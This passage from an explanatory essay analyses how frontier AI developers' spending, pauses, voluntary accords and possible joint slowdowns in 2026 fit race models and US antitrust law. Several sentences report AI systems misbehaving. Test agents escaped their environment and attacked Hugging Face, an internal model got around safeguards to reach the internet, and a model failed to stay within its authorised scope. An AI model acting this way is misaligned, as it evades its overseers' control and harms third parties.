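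A developer might spend sums like these because it hopes to become the only winner, but it could spend just as much if it expected to share the market. Suppose three developers are competing for a market that will yield $240 billion a year before the cost of computing. If each has an equal chance of taking the whole market, each can expect $80 billion a year on average, the same as if they shared it equally. Either belief could justify spending $800 billion over ten years. What the developer believes would affect how it divides its computing between getting ahead of rivals and serving customers, but published totals seldom separate the two.

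Zuckerberg said on a podcast in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that building too slowly and missing superintelligence would be a bigger risk. This makes AI development sound like a race with a finish line. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, also told investors in 2024 that spending too little was the greater risk, but his reason was more ordinary. He said Google could use any spare data centres for its other businesses.

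Demand also explains part of the spending, because a company that turns customers away for lack of computing power has reason to build data centres whatever it believes about AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because GPT-6 Astra was using so much computing power, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

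Losses are even harder to interpret, because a large loss doesn't necessarily mean that a company is spending heavily to win. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to an accounting rule. Anthropic had sold notes that investors could exchange for shares, and as the shares became more valuable, the notes counted as a larger liability. Its cash flow was positive, at $3.9 billion, and it still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

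NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that Anthropic could have trouble meeting its debts if growth slows, because its computing costs are largely fixed while its revenue depends on how much customers use its services. A developer in that position has to keep its models competitive to pay its bills, even if its leaders no longer believe that one firm will win the race.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

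In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs the safeguards for its models. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change follows the logic of *Racing to the Precipice*, in which only a developer with a comfortable lead has room to be careful. The pledge therefore lapses when the race is close, which is when the paper's model predicts the greatest danger.

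OpenAI slowed its training after a security breach in July. Some 1,200 AI agents that it was testing escaped their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It also moved resources to safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The pause had little visible effect on its products, since OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

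The next pause probably set OpenAI back more. In September an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests, according to Reuters. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the September pause had done real harm to its competitive position.

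Rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. These dates don't show how far OpenAI fell behind because of the pause, since Anthropic would probably have released the models anyway. Pausing training also frees chips for paying customers, and OpenAI needed chips that month, so it may have recovered some of the pause's cost.

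Anthropic took its largest step without an accident to prompt it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). At the recent pace of progress, frontier models gain about 1.6 points on the Epoch index in six weeks. That is several times the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in June, but much less than the 6-point gap between Anthropic and Google.

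The real delay will be shorter, because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the pause. But it also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Losing their work could slow Anthropic for longer than the pause. Any gain for rivals would appear only in 2027 models.

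Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, and on the day of the announcement its share price rose by 16 per cent according to UA.News, or 5 per cent according to CNBC. The rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because a broker also began recommending the shares that day.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that improves later models, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. If a new model would make research 50 per cent faster, Anthropic would do 14 days' work during the wait instead of 21, and would then need about five days with the new model to catch up. Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait, initially of 60 to 90 days, which would delay research by 20 to 30 days on the same assumption. The delay grows as AI becomes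 better at research, but it never exceeds the waiting period.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was much less demanding. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed on 29 September to have internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Companies of this size already have auditors and board committees for their finances, so even a developer that meant to race at full speed could sign without changing much.

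Admitting outside evaluators could cost more. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an outside evaluator, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, which doubts that evaluators with ties to the company can be independent. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes the commitment but thinks developers have given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Limited access also makes evaluators less likely to notice if a developer secretly speeds up its work.

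### The cartel objection

Several critics think the developers want to slow down for commercial reasons. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that customers can easily switch between chatbots, so each developer has to keep spending on better models just to hold its position. The developers could escape this only by agreeing not to compete, but competition law forbids that, and they would lose customers to Chinese open-weight models anyway. He thinks that frightening the government about superintelligence might win them both permission to cooperate and protection from Chinese competition.

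Rivals that cut their spending together keep the same chances of winning, so they can gain from a joint slowdown even if their product is perfectly safe. Semafor's Reed Albergotti makes a similar point about AI, arguing that each new generation of models costs more than the last and that investors would see a clearer path to profit if developers built them less often.

Rules can also keep newcomers out. If a smaller developer had to pay as much for outside evaluators as Anthropic pays Accenture, it would spend $200 million a year. That is about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in August, but two-thirds of Moonshot's in June. As early as 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking this kind of advantage.

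Amodei replies that regulation is the most effective way to pace AI because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate, and that it should apply only to developers at or near the frontier. He hasn't specified where the frontier begins, according to the Chinese version of a UA.News article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, and the definition matters greatly to start-ups and open-weight developers. OpenAI argues that without shared standards, careful developers would lose to reckless ones. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that companies are capturing their regulators, because capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, while AI regulation is now a prominent issue.

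So far the developers have not behaved much like a cartel. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 less than a month after Amodei's first essay and said it cost about 75 per cent less to run than Haiku 4.5. Members of a cartel would want to keep prices up. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, writes that Zuckerberg wants no part in such an arrangement, and a cartel would struggle to restrict anything if a company as rich as Meta stayed out. Still, rules that result from the fear of AI could protect incumbents even if that fear is sincere.

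### How competition law treats a joint slowdown

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement, including those between competitors to restrict output, without considering any justification. A promise by rival developers to stop building models looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*.

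Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An engineering association had banned competitive bidding, claiming that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided that competition was good for customers.

The legal risk of a pause depends on how developers arrange it. A developer that pauses by itself is fairly safe because it has agreed to nothing. A formal agreement among rivals carries the most risk. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would tell it to pause if a model failed a test. But the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that the developers agreed to restrict output.

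Regulators have previously punished companies for agreeing to hold back technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Those companies were slowing down a technology that protected people, so an AI developer could argue that an agreement to slow down AI would instead protect them.

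Developers in the United States have had little official guidance on working together since the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. It opened an inquiry into replacements in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*. A law on joint research gives only partial protection from antitrust claims, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes. In September, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let developers discuss safety. Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed the request as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

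Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the current name of Musk's AI company, for agreeing to slow down. They are asking for triple damages. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements and did not claim the safety concerns were fake.

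Congress could remove most of this antitrust risk by requiring developers to slow down, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Under the present rules, a developer is safest legally when it pauses alone, but that kind of restraint also hurts it most because its rivals can overtake it.

### What developers seem to believe

A developer's deals with its rivals are probably better evidence of what it believes than its essays or its total spending. Anthropic has agreed to pay Musk's SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power by 2029, or about $37 billion a year once all the capacity is available. If Musk thought that the first company to automate its research would take everything, he would be selling a leading competitor the means to beat him. He may not expect a single winner, or may no longer expect it to be his company. Google also rents computing power to Anthropic while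 competing with it.

Anthropic's voluntary six-week delay also suggests that its leaders didn't think a lead of a few weeks would decide the race. But they could believe that the decisive moment is still a year away, and that losing six weeks now would hurt the company less than an accident that brought harsh regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that when Anthropic leads, it has more influence over other companies' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. He still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

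The developers appear to expect a few winners, but also to fear that they would lose permanently if they were far behind when AI begins to improve itself. That fear is enough to keep them racing. In Gan's model, developers race hard even when each loser keeps a quarter of what the winner gets. Anthropic will have to reveal more about its views in January, when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough to start training. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if they are not. Extending it while OpenAI and Google trained at full speed would be much stronger evidence that Anthropic thinks it could recover from losing the lead than the first six weeks of delay.
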